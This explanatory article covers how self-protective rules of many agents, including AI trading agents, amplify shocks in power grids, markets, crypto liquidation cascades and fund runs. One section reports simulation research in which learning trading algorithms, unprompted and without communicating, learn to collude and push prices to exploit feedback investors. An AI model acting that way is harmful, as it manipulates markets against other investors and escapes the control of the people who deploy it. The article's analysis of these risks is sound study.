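# How cautious AI agents can make a financial system less stable

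## How can careful agents make a system less safe?

A self-protective rule is a rule or learned habit that leads an agent to cut its own exposure when it faces losses or danger. The agent may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. Examples include an investment fund that sells once its losses reach a limit and a depositor who withdraws at the first bad news about a bank. These rules usually protect an agent that acts alone, but when many agents follow them at once, their combined reaction can increase the danger for all of them. Economists have studied this effect in banks and securities markets for decades, and it has become more important as financial firms hand more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

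### Two cases from outside finance

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage transmission line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, but each attempt met the same fault, and local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. Over the same period, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the whole loss to data centres in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The data centres' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power, without any utility cutting them off.

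Each site had good reason to switch. A voltage dip can disrupt both the servers and their cooling, so backup power, usually a bank of batteries, takes over immediately. Most battery systems return the site to grid power once the voltage recovers. Some sites also had a rule that after three disturbances within about a minute, they would stay on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip that evening came sixteen seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that point and did not return for hours. NERC found no harm to reliability, since frequency rose only slightly and operators soon brought the voltage back to normal. But planners had prepared the grid for the sudden loss of power stations rather than of customers on this scale.

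It happened again in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, this time in two stages. After a line fault, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. According to preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and the local utility Dominion, the loss of that demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of data centres to disconnect. Net demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event in PJM's history. Operators brought the system back within its permitted limits in nine minutes.

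The line fault was the shock, a disturbance that starts outside the group of agents under study. Amplification occurs when the agents' reactions make the final disturbance larger than the shock. The first wave amplified the fault in the sense that a brief dip became a large surplus of power, but each site in that wave reacted only to the fault. In the second wave, sites reacted to the departures of other sites, and about 37 megawatts left for this reason for every 100 that left because of the fault.

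San Francisco had a milder version in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. It had introduced the check out of caution, and the check had worked well in smaller outages. A commentator at Stanford CIS observed that some of the stalled cars blocked other robotaxis, and that such a jam is hard to clear with methods that treat every car as independent.

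### The fallacy of composition

The counting rule and the confirmation check both rest on the assumption that the whole system is safe if every agent limits its own losses. This is a fallacy of composition, the inference that what holds for each part must hold for all the parts together. Switching to batteries protects a data centre, but a thousand such switches do not necessarily protect the grid, because together they change the voltage that each site took as given.

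Whether self-protection makes the agents safer as a group depends on how much their own actions add to the danger they are trying to escape. Suppose a hundred agents face the same danger. Any one of them can cut its exposure and avoid a loss of 5, but doing so disturbs the system and adds 0.1 to every agent's losses, including its own. Each agent therefore gains 4.9 by acting, whatever the others do. If all hundred act, each avoids a loss of 5 but suffers an added loss of 10, so they all end up worse off than if none had acted, even though no agent miscalculated. If each action instead adds only 0.02 to every agent's losses and all hundred act, each avoids a loss of 5 and suffers an added loss of 2, so they all end up better off.

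In the first version, each act does 10 units of harm, of which 9.9 fall on other agents. Economists call those 9.9 units an externality, because they fall on others and the agent does not count them. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services and was writing in a personal capacity, described the calculation from the data-centre operator's side in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*: a transfer to battery "costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The transfer does its harm to power stations elsewhere, which must cut their output at once.

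In this example, each agent's reason to act stays the same however many others act. Often, though, the reason gets stronger as more agents act, which economists call strategic complementarity. This happened in the second wave in Virginia, where each site that left raised the voltage and gave the remaining sites more reason to leave. It also happens in a run, when many investors or depositors withdraw at once because each fears being left behind.

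### How regulators came to separate the firm from the system

Bank supervisors met the same problem. Crockett was general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, when he gave the speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) to an international conference of supervisors. The speech distinguished two aims that supervisors had tended to mix. The microprudential aim is to limit the chance that any single institution fails. The macroprudential aim is to limit the cost to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble together.

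Crockett summarised the microprudential view as the belief that the financial system will be stable if every firm in it is sound. He thought this standard was too strict, because the occasional failure of one firm does little damage and a supervisor who prevents every failure weakens market discipline. He also thought that pursuing it could fail to keep the system stable. A bank acts sensibly when it tightens its lending in a recession, but if all banks do so, the economy weakens further and the loans already on their books go bad. Cutting exposures as market prices fall can likewise deepen the fall. Crockett granted that the view is, at one level, a truism, since there is no crisis if every institution stays sound. But the steps each institution takes to protect itself may not keep them all sound.

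*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, a working paper by another economist at the same institution (Borio, 2003), traced the disagreement to different models of risk. On the microprudential view, risk is exogenous, meaning it comes from outside and a firm can only prepare for it. On the macroprudential view, risk is partly endogenous, because the firms' own behaviour creates some of it. Borio compared the first to a game against nature and the second to a game among players whose moves determine how much risk there is. The soundness of every firm is therefore neither necessary for a stable system, since some failures are harmless, nor sufficient, since much depends on how firms pursue soundness.

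The distinction affects how an authority sets its limits. A bottom-up standard is based on each firm's own risks, with no target for the total. A top-down standard starts from the loss that the whole system can bear and works back to each firm's contribution. The two approaches can lead to opposite policies. Borio recalled that in the early 1990s one American supervisor was tightening its standards on banks' property lending while the Federal Reserve, the central bank, worried about the effect on overall risk.

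Developers of trading software face a similar choice. When they test an agent against recorded prices, they adopt the exogenous view, perhaps without noticing, because recorded prices do not move when the agent sells.

### Prices, liquidity and attitudes to risk

Price plays the same role in a financial market as voltage did in Virginia. It is a common signal that agents react to and that their reactions change. Price impact is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price. Liquidity is how easily a holder can sell an asset quickly without lowering its price. Price impact is greater when liquidity is lower, so a sale that barely changes the price in a liquid market can lower it a lot in an illiquid one. A fire sale occurs when sellers are forced to sell in an illiquid market and accept less than an unhurried seller would get.

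Agents also differ in what they try to avoid. A risk-averse agent dislikes uncertain outcomes, while a loss-averse agent weighs a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose a coin toss pays 150 on heads and costs 100 on tails, for an average gain of 25. An agent that counts every unit of loss twice values the toss at minus 25 and refuses it. The same agent would choose a toss that pays 250 or nothing over a sure 120, because the toss is worth 125 on average and involves no loss. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would take the sure 120. In a market, a loss-averse investor's behaviour may change once the price drops below what the investor paid, while a risk-averse investor may cut back merely because prices have begun to swing more widely.

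An agent can follow a self-protective rule without disliking risk or loss. The counting rule in the data centres, for example, was a setting on a piece of equipment. Agents that respond to a disturbance in the same way affect the system in the same way, whatever their preferences.

### Neither malice nor malfunction

Self-protective agents can together cause a market to fall without a common plan, and the fall hurts them too. This differs from collusion, in which agents profit jointly at someone else's expense, and from a deliberate attempt to crash a market. Warnings about AI in finance often combine several dangers. In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify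 market stress*). *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research on something close to collusion, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

Malfunction is harder to rule out, and the engineers disagree about it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that in the 2026 event the data centres were "too sensitive" to voltage and disconnected too early. Savalia, discussing the 2024 event in Power Magazine, rejected that diagnosis and argued that "no individual setting was wrong"; the operators had copied designs from campus to campus, and nobody had coordinated the counting rule with the way utilities reconnect a faulty line. Both may be right about the events they were discussing. In 2024 most of the demand disconnected only at the third dip, as the counting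 rule required, whereas in 2026 nearly 3,000 megawatts disconnected after a single fault that the grid had cleared properly. Even in 2026 the equipment did what its owners had set it to do, and any one building would have passed a test.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that a software system can behave badly even when its components behave well, so an assessment has to look at the whole system.

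### Three kinds of automated agent

Fixed-rule algorithms follow instructions that a person wrote in advance. A stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, is a simple example. Leveraged exchange-traded funds follow a more elaborate rule. A fund that promises twice the daily return on a share index holds, in effect, £200 of shares for every £100 of its investors' money and owes the other £100. If shares fall by 10 per cent, it has £180 of shares but only £80 of investors' money, so it must sell £20 of shares to return to a ratio of two to one. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, cites recent turbulence in South Korea as evidence that this rebalancing can amplify falls in share prices.

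Reinforcement learning produces agents whose rules nobody writes. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which in trading is usually profit or loss. Over many repetitions it shifts towards actions that have led to higher total reward. A Q-learning agent, one of the simplest kinds, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each situation s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

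Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The formula has no term for caution, but if selling early in a falling market brought better rewards during training, the agent will learn to do so, even though nobody programmed this self-protective rule. When the reward includes only the agent's own profit and loss, the calculation leaves out the externality.

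There is little public evidence that such agents trade with real money on a large scale. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, treated them as a scenario. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, many firms in the market then seemed to use machine learning mostly in supervised form, in which a model learns from past examples with known answers. The summary described "deep trading agents", which select and execute their own strategies, as a possibility to prepare for. Hall's warning of November 2026 was still about what trading agents could do.

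LLM agents make decisions using a large language model (LLM), which reasons over a text description of prices, news, the agent's holdings and its instructions. Their caution may come from a sentence in those instructions or from patterns in the model's training text. The Bank of England's committee found that British financial firms were increasingly adopting AI models and agents. The firms have mostly not let them make trades. Breeden (2026), a Bank of England official, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly, and that shoppers' agents mostly recommended purchases and left people to complete them. Agents may handle deposits next. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could accelerate bank runs because they may move money faster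 than a bank can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

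## How does selling to limit a loss push prices down further?

An investor that has borrowed may have to sell after a loss even if it expects prices to recover. Suppose a fund owns assets of 100 and owes 90. The remaining 10 is its equity, the investors' own money. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10, the most its lender allows. If the assets lose 1 per cent of their value, the fund has 99 and still owes 90, so its equity falls to 9. Equity of 9 supports assets of only 90, so the fund must sell assets worth 9, about 9 per cent of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

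The sale makes the fund a little safer, because it would now take a further fall of 10 per cent to wipe out the equity, rather than 9.1 per cent. If prices had risen by 1 per cent instead, equity would have grown to 11, and the limit would have let the fund borrow and buy another 9. A long rise in prices therefore leaves such funds with large holdings to sell when prices fall.

### The loop gain

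How much the sale hurts other investors depends on its price impact. Suppose funds like this one hold a share a of the market, each with leverage L, and selling 1 per cent of the market lowers the price by m per cent. When the price falls by 1 per cent, each fund sells (L − 1) per cent of its holdings, which comes to a(L − 1) per cent of the market. That selling lowers the price by a further k per cent, where

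k = m × a × (L − 1)

This k is the loop gain, the further price fall caused by the selling that one unit of price fall triggers. The further fall triggers more selling, which lowers the price by k² per cent, then k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite total:

total fall = shock ÷ (1 − k)

With m at 0.5, L at 10 and a at 0.1, k is 0.45, and a shock of 2 per cent becomes a fall of about 3.6 per cent. If the funds hold twice as much of the market, k is 0.9 and the same shock becomes a fall of 20 per cent. Doubling the funds' share therefore makes the extra fall caused by their selling eleven times as large. Once k reaches 1, the rounds of selling no longer shrink and the formula no longer applies. Selling then stops only when the funds run out of assets or other investors step in.

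Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derived the same formula for automated selling rules in wealth management and checked it by simulating the rounds one after another. A gain of 0.5 doubled the initial fall, as predicted, and a gain of 0.95 multiplied it by 19.89, against a predicted 20. Kohli explains that the formula contains L − 1 rather than L because the price fall has already reduced the value of the fund's holdings, so the fund has that much less to sell. Leaving out the 1 matters little at a leverage of 10, but at a leverage of 2 it would double the estimated gain. A fund with no debt has a leverage of 1, so a leverage limit gives it no reason to sell.

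The formula is a linear approximation that assumes each round of selling is proportional to the last price fall and that m is constant. The approximation is poor in the tenfold case. Under the formula, the funds' selling lowers the price by 18 per cent, but they hold only 20 per cent of the market, so with m at 0.5 they could lower it by only 10 per cent even if they sold everything. Each round also leaves them with less to sell. If the calculation accounts for this, the 2 per cent shock becomes a fall of about 7 per cent, by which time the funds have sold about half of their holdings. In the milder case the correction is small, from 3.6 per cent to 3.4.

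Price impact may also weaken as sales grow. Kohli's main simulations use a square-root rule, under which a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Each extra unit sold then lowers the price less than the one before, so the gain falls as selling mounts and cascades tend to limit themselves. In the same simulations, though, impact rises with recent volatility, which makes the gain higher in an already turbulent market, and both effects are present in a real crash.

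### Value-at-risk limits, margin calls and stop-loss orders

Rules other than leverage limits also create this loop. Many banks and funds instead limit their value-at-risk, the loss that they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, an investor with assets of 100 has a value-at-risk of about 2.3. If that is also its limit and the standard deviation doubles, the investor must sell half its assets to get back within the limit, even if it has lost nothing. Its selling makes prices swing more widely, which raises the measured risk of every other investor with a similar model. Kohli cites a 2004 study in which Jon Danielsson and colleagues showed that prices become more volatile when value-at-risk limits apply uniformly to all investors.

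Lenders' caution can add to these sales through margin calls. Margin is the part of a position that an investor must fund with its own money. A margin of 10 per cent is the same as a leverage limit of 10, but lenders often raise it when markets become volatile. Suppose that after the 1 per cent fall in the first example, the lender raises the margin to 15 per cent. The fund's equity of 9 now supports assets of only 60, so it must sell 39 instead of 9. If the sale makes the market more volatile, lenders have reason to raise margins again, which economists call a margin spiral. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen's 2009 model, which Kohli also cites, formalised the link between an asset's liquidity and funding liquidity, the ease of borrowing against the asset. Lenders raise margins to protect themselves, but when many do so, the forced sales can lower the value of the assets that secure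 their loans.

Investors can use stop-loss orders without borrowing. Unlike the selling caused by leverage limits, the selling from these orders comes in lumps. Suppose investors have placed stop orders on 1 per cent of the market at each whole-number price below 100. With m at 0.5, the orders triggered at each price lower it by about half a point. That is only half the distance to the next orders, so the loop gain is about 0.5. Suppose instead that investors have placed orders on 4 per cent of the market at 97 and none elsewhere. The gain is zero until the price reaches 97, and then the price drops to about 95 at once. An observer who estimated the gain from the fall between 100 and 98 would have measured zero and missed the danger.

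Investors who set their stop orders independently may still choose similar prices, such as a round number or a recent low. When the market falls to that level, each stop becomes an order to sell at whatever price is available. After many stops have triggered, that may be well below the price the investor chose.

### October 1987

The best-known case of such a loop is the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Many large investors were then using portfolio insurance, a formula for moving from shares into cash as prices fell, to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. In one version, the fund holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the gap between its value and the floor. A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3 holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth 94 and the gap is 14, so it may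 hold only 42 in shares. Its shares are now worth 54, so it must sell 12, which is twice its loss of 6. The formula for the loop gain is the same as before, with the multiple in place of leverage. A fund that has borrowed nothing can therefore sell as prices fall, just as a borrower does.

Kohli reports that investors had been using such formulas to manage $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. Kohli draws on the Brady report, by the presidential task force that investigated the crash, and on later work by the economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland.

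These sums were large, but they were only a few per cent of the American stock market. Suppose the share was 3 per cent, the multiple was 3 and m was again 0.5. The loop gain is then 0.03, so the selling would have made the fall only about 3 per cent larger than the shock. If portfolio insurance caused much of the fall, its selling must have moved prices far more than it would in normal trading.

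Gennotte and Leland's explanation was that other investors could not see how much of the selling was mechanical. Investors will buy at a small discount if they know that a large sale has nothing to do with the company's prospects. If they cannot tell, they may suspect that the sellers have bad news, lower their estimate of what the shares are worth and refuse to buy. Hidden selling therefore raises m in the formula. With m at 10 instead of 0.5, the gain in this example would be 0.6, and a shock would grow to two and a half times its original size. On this view, the insured funds could have done less harm with the same trading formulas if they had announced their sales in advance.

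### The crypto cascade of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges provide much better data on forced selling, because some of them publish every trade. Most of their derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders can use very high leverage. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the deposit, compared with 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. In the paper's example, a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10 per cent fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position when the price has fallen 9 per cent. In effect, the exchange has attached a stop-loss order to every position, to protect itself and the traders on the other side.

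On 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced a tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14 per cent, from that day's high of $122,574 to a low of $104,783. Some smaller tokens briefly lost almost all their value, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*; one called ATOM went from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Estimates of the liquidations differ widely. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts them at more than $19 billion in roughly a day. Proof of Talk, a crypto conference, reports that the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, treated $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counted just over $5 billion for the day, including $3.5 billion within one hour, and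 that total was still about 17 times the daily average.

None of these totals shows how much of the selling was a reaction to earlier selling. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), by Ramon Marc Garcia Seuma, could not measure this on Binance, which no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. A later paper, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), used Hyperliquid, an exchange that records every position and forced trade on a public blockchain. It estimated the loop gain directly, by multiplying how far the price fell for each dollar of forced selling by how many dollars of forced selling came with each unit of price fall. The table restates the estimates in more familiar units.

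| Period (UTC) | Price fall per $100 million of forced selling | Forced selling per 1% price fall | Loop gain | Total forced selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 1.0% | $3.1 million | 0.03 | $80 million |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | 1.0% | $9.8 million | 0.10 | $55 million |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.3% | $58.7 million | 0.20 | $644 million |
| 21:20–22:10 | 2.1% | $6.8 million | 0.14 | $71 million |
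| 22:10–24:00 | 23.8% | $0.1 million | 0.03 | $1 million |

The gain peaked at about 0.2, which would turn a fall of 10 per cent into one of 12.5 per cent. A dangerous loop needs both heavy forced selling and a large price impact from each dollar sold, and that evening the two occurred at different times. In the worst half hour, each percentage point of price fall triggered nineteen times as much forced selling as on the day before, but each dollar sold moved the price only a third as far. By late evening, hardly anyone was left to liquidate, but each dollar sold moved the price about 24 times as far as on the previous day, although this estimate rests on very few trades.

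A second calculation gives a similar gain of 0.12. Garcia Seuma took the $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour as the initial shock and compared it with the $733 million total over the following hours. This method probably understates the gain, because some of those first sales must have been reactions to earlier ones. The direct estimate does not have this problem, but it averages over a period when the price and the supply of buyers were changing quickly.

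The gain also stayed low because Hyperliquid's backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63 per cent of forced selling after the crash began. In the worst minute, at 21:19, it absorbed $576 million out of $641 million. The table includes only the sales that reached the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, where they could move the price. If all the forced selling had gone to the order book and moved the price by the same amount per dollar, the gain in the worst half hour would have been about 0.5 and the shock would have roughly doubled.

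Most crypto exchanges use automatic deleveraging as a last resort when such a pool is not enough. Suppose the price falls so fast that the exchange can close the position in Chitra's example only after a 12 per cent drop. The trader has lost $1,200 but deposited only $1,000, so the exchange is $200 short of what it owes the traders who bet on a fall. If many positions fail this way and the exchange's reserves run out, it closes some of the winning positions against the losing ones. Most exchanges choose which winners to close by multiplying each trader's profit by the trader's leverage. On 10 October Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Most of these closures came between 21:16 and 21:21, according to data in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

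Automatic deleveraging weakens the loop because it removes a losing position without a sale in the open market. Traders with winning positions bear the cost, and Chitra estimated that they lost between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more than Hyperliquid needed to cover its shortfall. But the method may also cause some selling. Some traders who own bitcoin also bet on a fall as a hedge, and if the exchange closes that bet, they may sell the bitcoin to avoid the risk. Coin Metrics describes automatic deleveraging as part of the feedback loop, whereas Garcia Seuma compares the backstop to a circuit breaker. Both effects are possible, and the order-book data from one exchange cannot show how much hedgers sold elsewhere.

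The main limit of the low estimate of the gain is that it covers only Hyperliquid, one exchange among many. Traders quickly bring prices on different exchanges into line, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid can trigger liquidations on Binance, and those can lower the price on Hyperliquid. If five exchanges each had a gain of 0.15 and each one's sales moved the common price, the gain for the whole market would be 0.75, enough to quadruple a shock. Nobody has measured the gain across exchanges.

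On Binance, three tokens that customers could use as collateral also fell far below the value of the assets they were supposed to track. Customers who had borrowed against these tokens then faced liquidation because their collateral had lost value, regardless of how their trades had done. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Some observers blamed the tokens for the whole crash, and *Where does the criticality live?* calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade". Binance disputed this in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, saying that prices reached their low between 21:20 and 21:21 and that the tokens lost their value after 21:36. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but the timing fits the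 Hyperliquid record, in which forced selling peaked at 21:19, so the collateral's failure looks more like a result of the first fall than its cause.

If the loop gain formula describes crashes well, a given shock should grow more when the gain is high beforehand, which would make the gain a useful warning. Garcia Seuma tested this on 157 episodes in bitcoin futures and found no sign of it. The formula predicts a slope of 1 between the two quantities on a suitable scale, but the estimate was −0.24, with a margin of error from −0.77 to 0.28. The prediction also failed with better data on price impact. One reason is that price impact was lower when more positions were at risk, so the two parts of the gain tended to offset each other. The formula explains how one sale leads to another, but a gain estimated in calm conditions does little to predict how bad a crash will be.

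Garcia Seuma instead attributes the cascade's severity to the size of the shock, the number of liquidation levels in the price's path and the disappearance of buyers. Quoted trading costs for the six main coins on Hyperliquid averaged between 3.2 and 9.1 times their normal level during the cascade, as dealers and other traders withdrew their offers. The study could not test whether a full map of liquidation levels would have predicted the damage. The stop-loss example above suggests that it might have, because a cluster of orders at 97 does not affect prices until the price reaches that level.

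### Pushing prices into known selling rules

Such a map would also help a trader who wanted to cause a fall. Suppose a market consists of 100 units at a price of 100, selling one unit lowers the price by 0.5, and other investors have stop orders on 4 units at 97. A trader borrows 6 units and sells them at an average of 98.5, which pushes the price from 100 to 97. This triggers the stop orders, and the price falls to 95. The trader then buys back 6 units at an average of 96.5, which raises the price to 98. The profit is 2 per unit, or 12 in total. Without the stop orders, the trader would have bought back at an average of 98.5 and earned nothing. The investors with stop orders sold their units at an average of 96, and the price is now 98.

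Economists call this predatory trading. It works only if the trader can predict what the seller will do, as with a leveraged fund close to its limit or an exchange-traded fund that must rebalance every day. Caution can therefore cost an investor money even without an outside shock. The strategy is riskier when there are other buyers, who may step in before the price reaches 97. The stops then do not trigger, and the trader must buy back at a loss.

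Predatory trading complicates the lesson of 1987. If a fund announces its selling rule, buyers know that its sales carry no bad news, so the sales push prices down less. But the announcement also shows predatory traders how far the price must fall before the fund sells. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many investors have money ready to buy. On Hyperliquid, where every position is public, predatory traders already have the information. Chitra lists two earlier episodes there, an attack that used a token called JellyJelly and a price spike in another called XPL, as examples of how traders can exploit or strain a new kind of market.

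*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), which presents joint work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, models a market with a few informed speculators, some arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing, and positive-feedback investors, who buy after rises and sell after falls. Anyone who follows a stop-loss order, a leverage limit or portfolio insurance is a positive-feedback investor when prices fall. The speculators can profit together by trading hard in the same direction, which moves the price away from the asset's true value, and reversing their trades once the feedback investors follow. In the downward version, which Dou calls a negative bubble, the speculators sell first, the feedback investors sell after them at worse prices, and the speculators buy back cheaply. Human traders would have to work out this strategy and would usually have to talk to each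 other to share it, but in the paper's simulations learning algorithms adopted it without doing either.

Coordinating this is harder than ordinary price-fixing for two reasons. Once the price is far from its true value, each speculator gains by getting out before the others, so the plan tends to break down just when it is about to become profitable. And if a speculator deviates early and no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish that speculator.

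The algorithms overcame both obstacles in the simulations when feedback trading was strong. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, explains that the pattern appeared with agents that could anticipate how their trades would change the market, but not with the simple Q-learning agents described earlier, which only react to past results. The more capable agents learned rules tied to price levels, broadly similar to those in the group's earlier work on collusion. In that work, each agent held back because it had learned that a deviation would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade aggressively. The agents never communicated, and nobody had instructed them to manipulate the price.

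Goldstein considers such experiments quite a credible guide to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in a laboratory. This is a fair point about the agents, but not about the simulated market. The feedback investors in the simulations keep following the price, whereas real ones might change their rules after repeated losses, and real arbitrageurs might have more money. The simulations show that planning algorithms can learn to exploit selling rules, but not how often this would be profitable in real markets.

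The group's earlier work on collusion suggests a less direct danger. In that work, simple Q-learning speculators traded less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid. Lower liquidity raises m, and so increases the loop gain for every leveraged fund and every cluster of stop orders in the same market, even if the speculators never try to trigger those orders.

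## Why do careful investors run from a fund or bank that could survive?

A bank deposit has no market price, but other depositors can still lower its value by withdrawing. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, traces the danger to a mismatch between deposits, which depositors can withdraw at any time, and loans, which the bank cannot quickly sell at a high price. If too many depositors want their money at once, the bank has to liquidate investments that might have paid everyone in full.

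### Two outcomes from the same bank

Most later work on runs builds on a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983 in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. In the model, people deposit money in a bank, which invests it. Later, each depositor learns privately whether they need cash now or can wait until the investment matures. Each unit invested returns 1 if the bank ends the investment early and more than 1 if it matures.

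Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, each 1 invested grows to 1.5 at maturity, and 20 people will turn out to need cash early. The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. This is a form of insurance, since nobody knows in advance who the 20 will be. Someone who invested alone and needed cash early would get only 1. If only those 20 withdraw, the bank cashes in investments worth 22 to pay them. The remaining 78 grows to 117, so the 80 people who waited get about 1.46 each, more than the 1.1 they would have got by withdrawing early.

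Now suppose each depositor expects all the others to withdraw. The bank can raise only 100 and has promised 110, so it can pay about 90 people before the money runs out. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so even depositors who don't need cash hurry to withdraw. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once 73 people withdraw, because the bank can then pay less than 1.1 to those who wait.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that each depositor is doing the best they can given what the others do. The investment is equally good in both. Diamond and Dybvig emphasise that a run does real damage rather than just reflecting other problems. In this example, the depositors receive 100 in total after a run, compared with 139 without one.

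The bank is vulnerable to a run because it promises people who withdraw early more than their share of the investment would fetch. If it paid them only 1, waiting would always return 1.5 and nobody would have a reason to run, but people who needed cash early would lose their insurance.

### What one investor's exit costs the others

Investors in a mutual fund own shares in a pool of assets, and an investor who redeems, or hands shares back for cash, receives their current value rather than a fixed amount. Investors still have a reason to run, because the fund has to sell assets to pay those who leave, and the cost of selling falls on those who stay. Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang modelled this in 2010.

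Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper for the European Central Bank, restate this model as a game and use it to test AI investors, some of which left when staying would have paid more. The fund has N investors with one share each, and W of them redeem. Everyone who redeems receives R₁. To raise that sum, the fund must sell assets worth (1 + λ)R₁, where λ is the liquidation cost. What is left then earns a return of R × θ, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. Each investor who stays receives

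[N − W(1 + λ)] ÷ (N − W) × R₁ × R × θ

The fraction shows how much of the original assets still backs each remaining share. In the paper's main example, N is 50, λ is 0.25, R is 2 and R₁ is 1. Twenty of the investors are passive and never leave. The other 30 decide at the same moment whether to leave.

In a fund with θ at 0.6, redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, 1.125 if ten others leave, exactly 1 if twenty do, and only about 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay if they expect fewer than twenty others to leave and redeem if they expect more. This incentive to do what others do is called strategic complementarity, and it strengthens as the run grows. The first ten departures lower the payoff from staying by 0.075 and the next ten by 0.125, because fewer investors remain to share the cost of each sale.

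In the bank example, depositors hurry because the bank runs out of money after paying about ninety of them. This fund cannot run out, because even if all 30 active investors redeem, it can pay them in full by selling 37.5 of its 50 units of assets. They still run, to avoid bearing the selling costs.

Passive investors lose the most in a run. If all 30 of the other investors leave a fund with θ at 0.6, each of them gets 1 instead of 1.2, and each of the 20 passive investors gets 0.75 instead of 1.2. In total, the investors who leave lose 6 and the passive investors lose 9.

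### When a run can happen

If θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else leaves, so all 30 investors redeem regardless of what they expect the others to do. If θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77), staying pays more than 1 even if the other 29 leave, so everyone stays. Between these values, either outcome can occur.

| Strength of investments (θ) | Payoff from staying if nobody else leaves | Payoff from staying if 29 others leave | Number of leavers at which staying pays exactly 1 |
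|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 6.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 20.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 24.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 28.6 |

When the fund's strength is 0.52, an investor should leave if they expect at least seven of the 29 others to leave. At 0.75, they should leave only if they expect all 29 to leave. A run is therefore harder to start on a stronger fund, even within the range where a run is possible.

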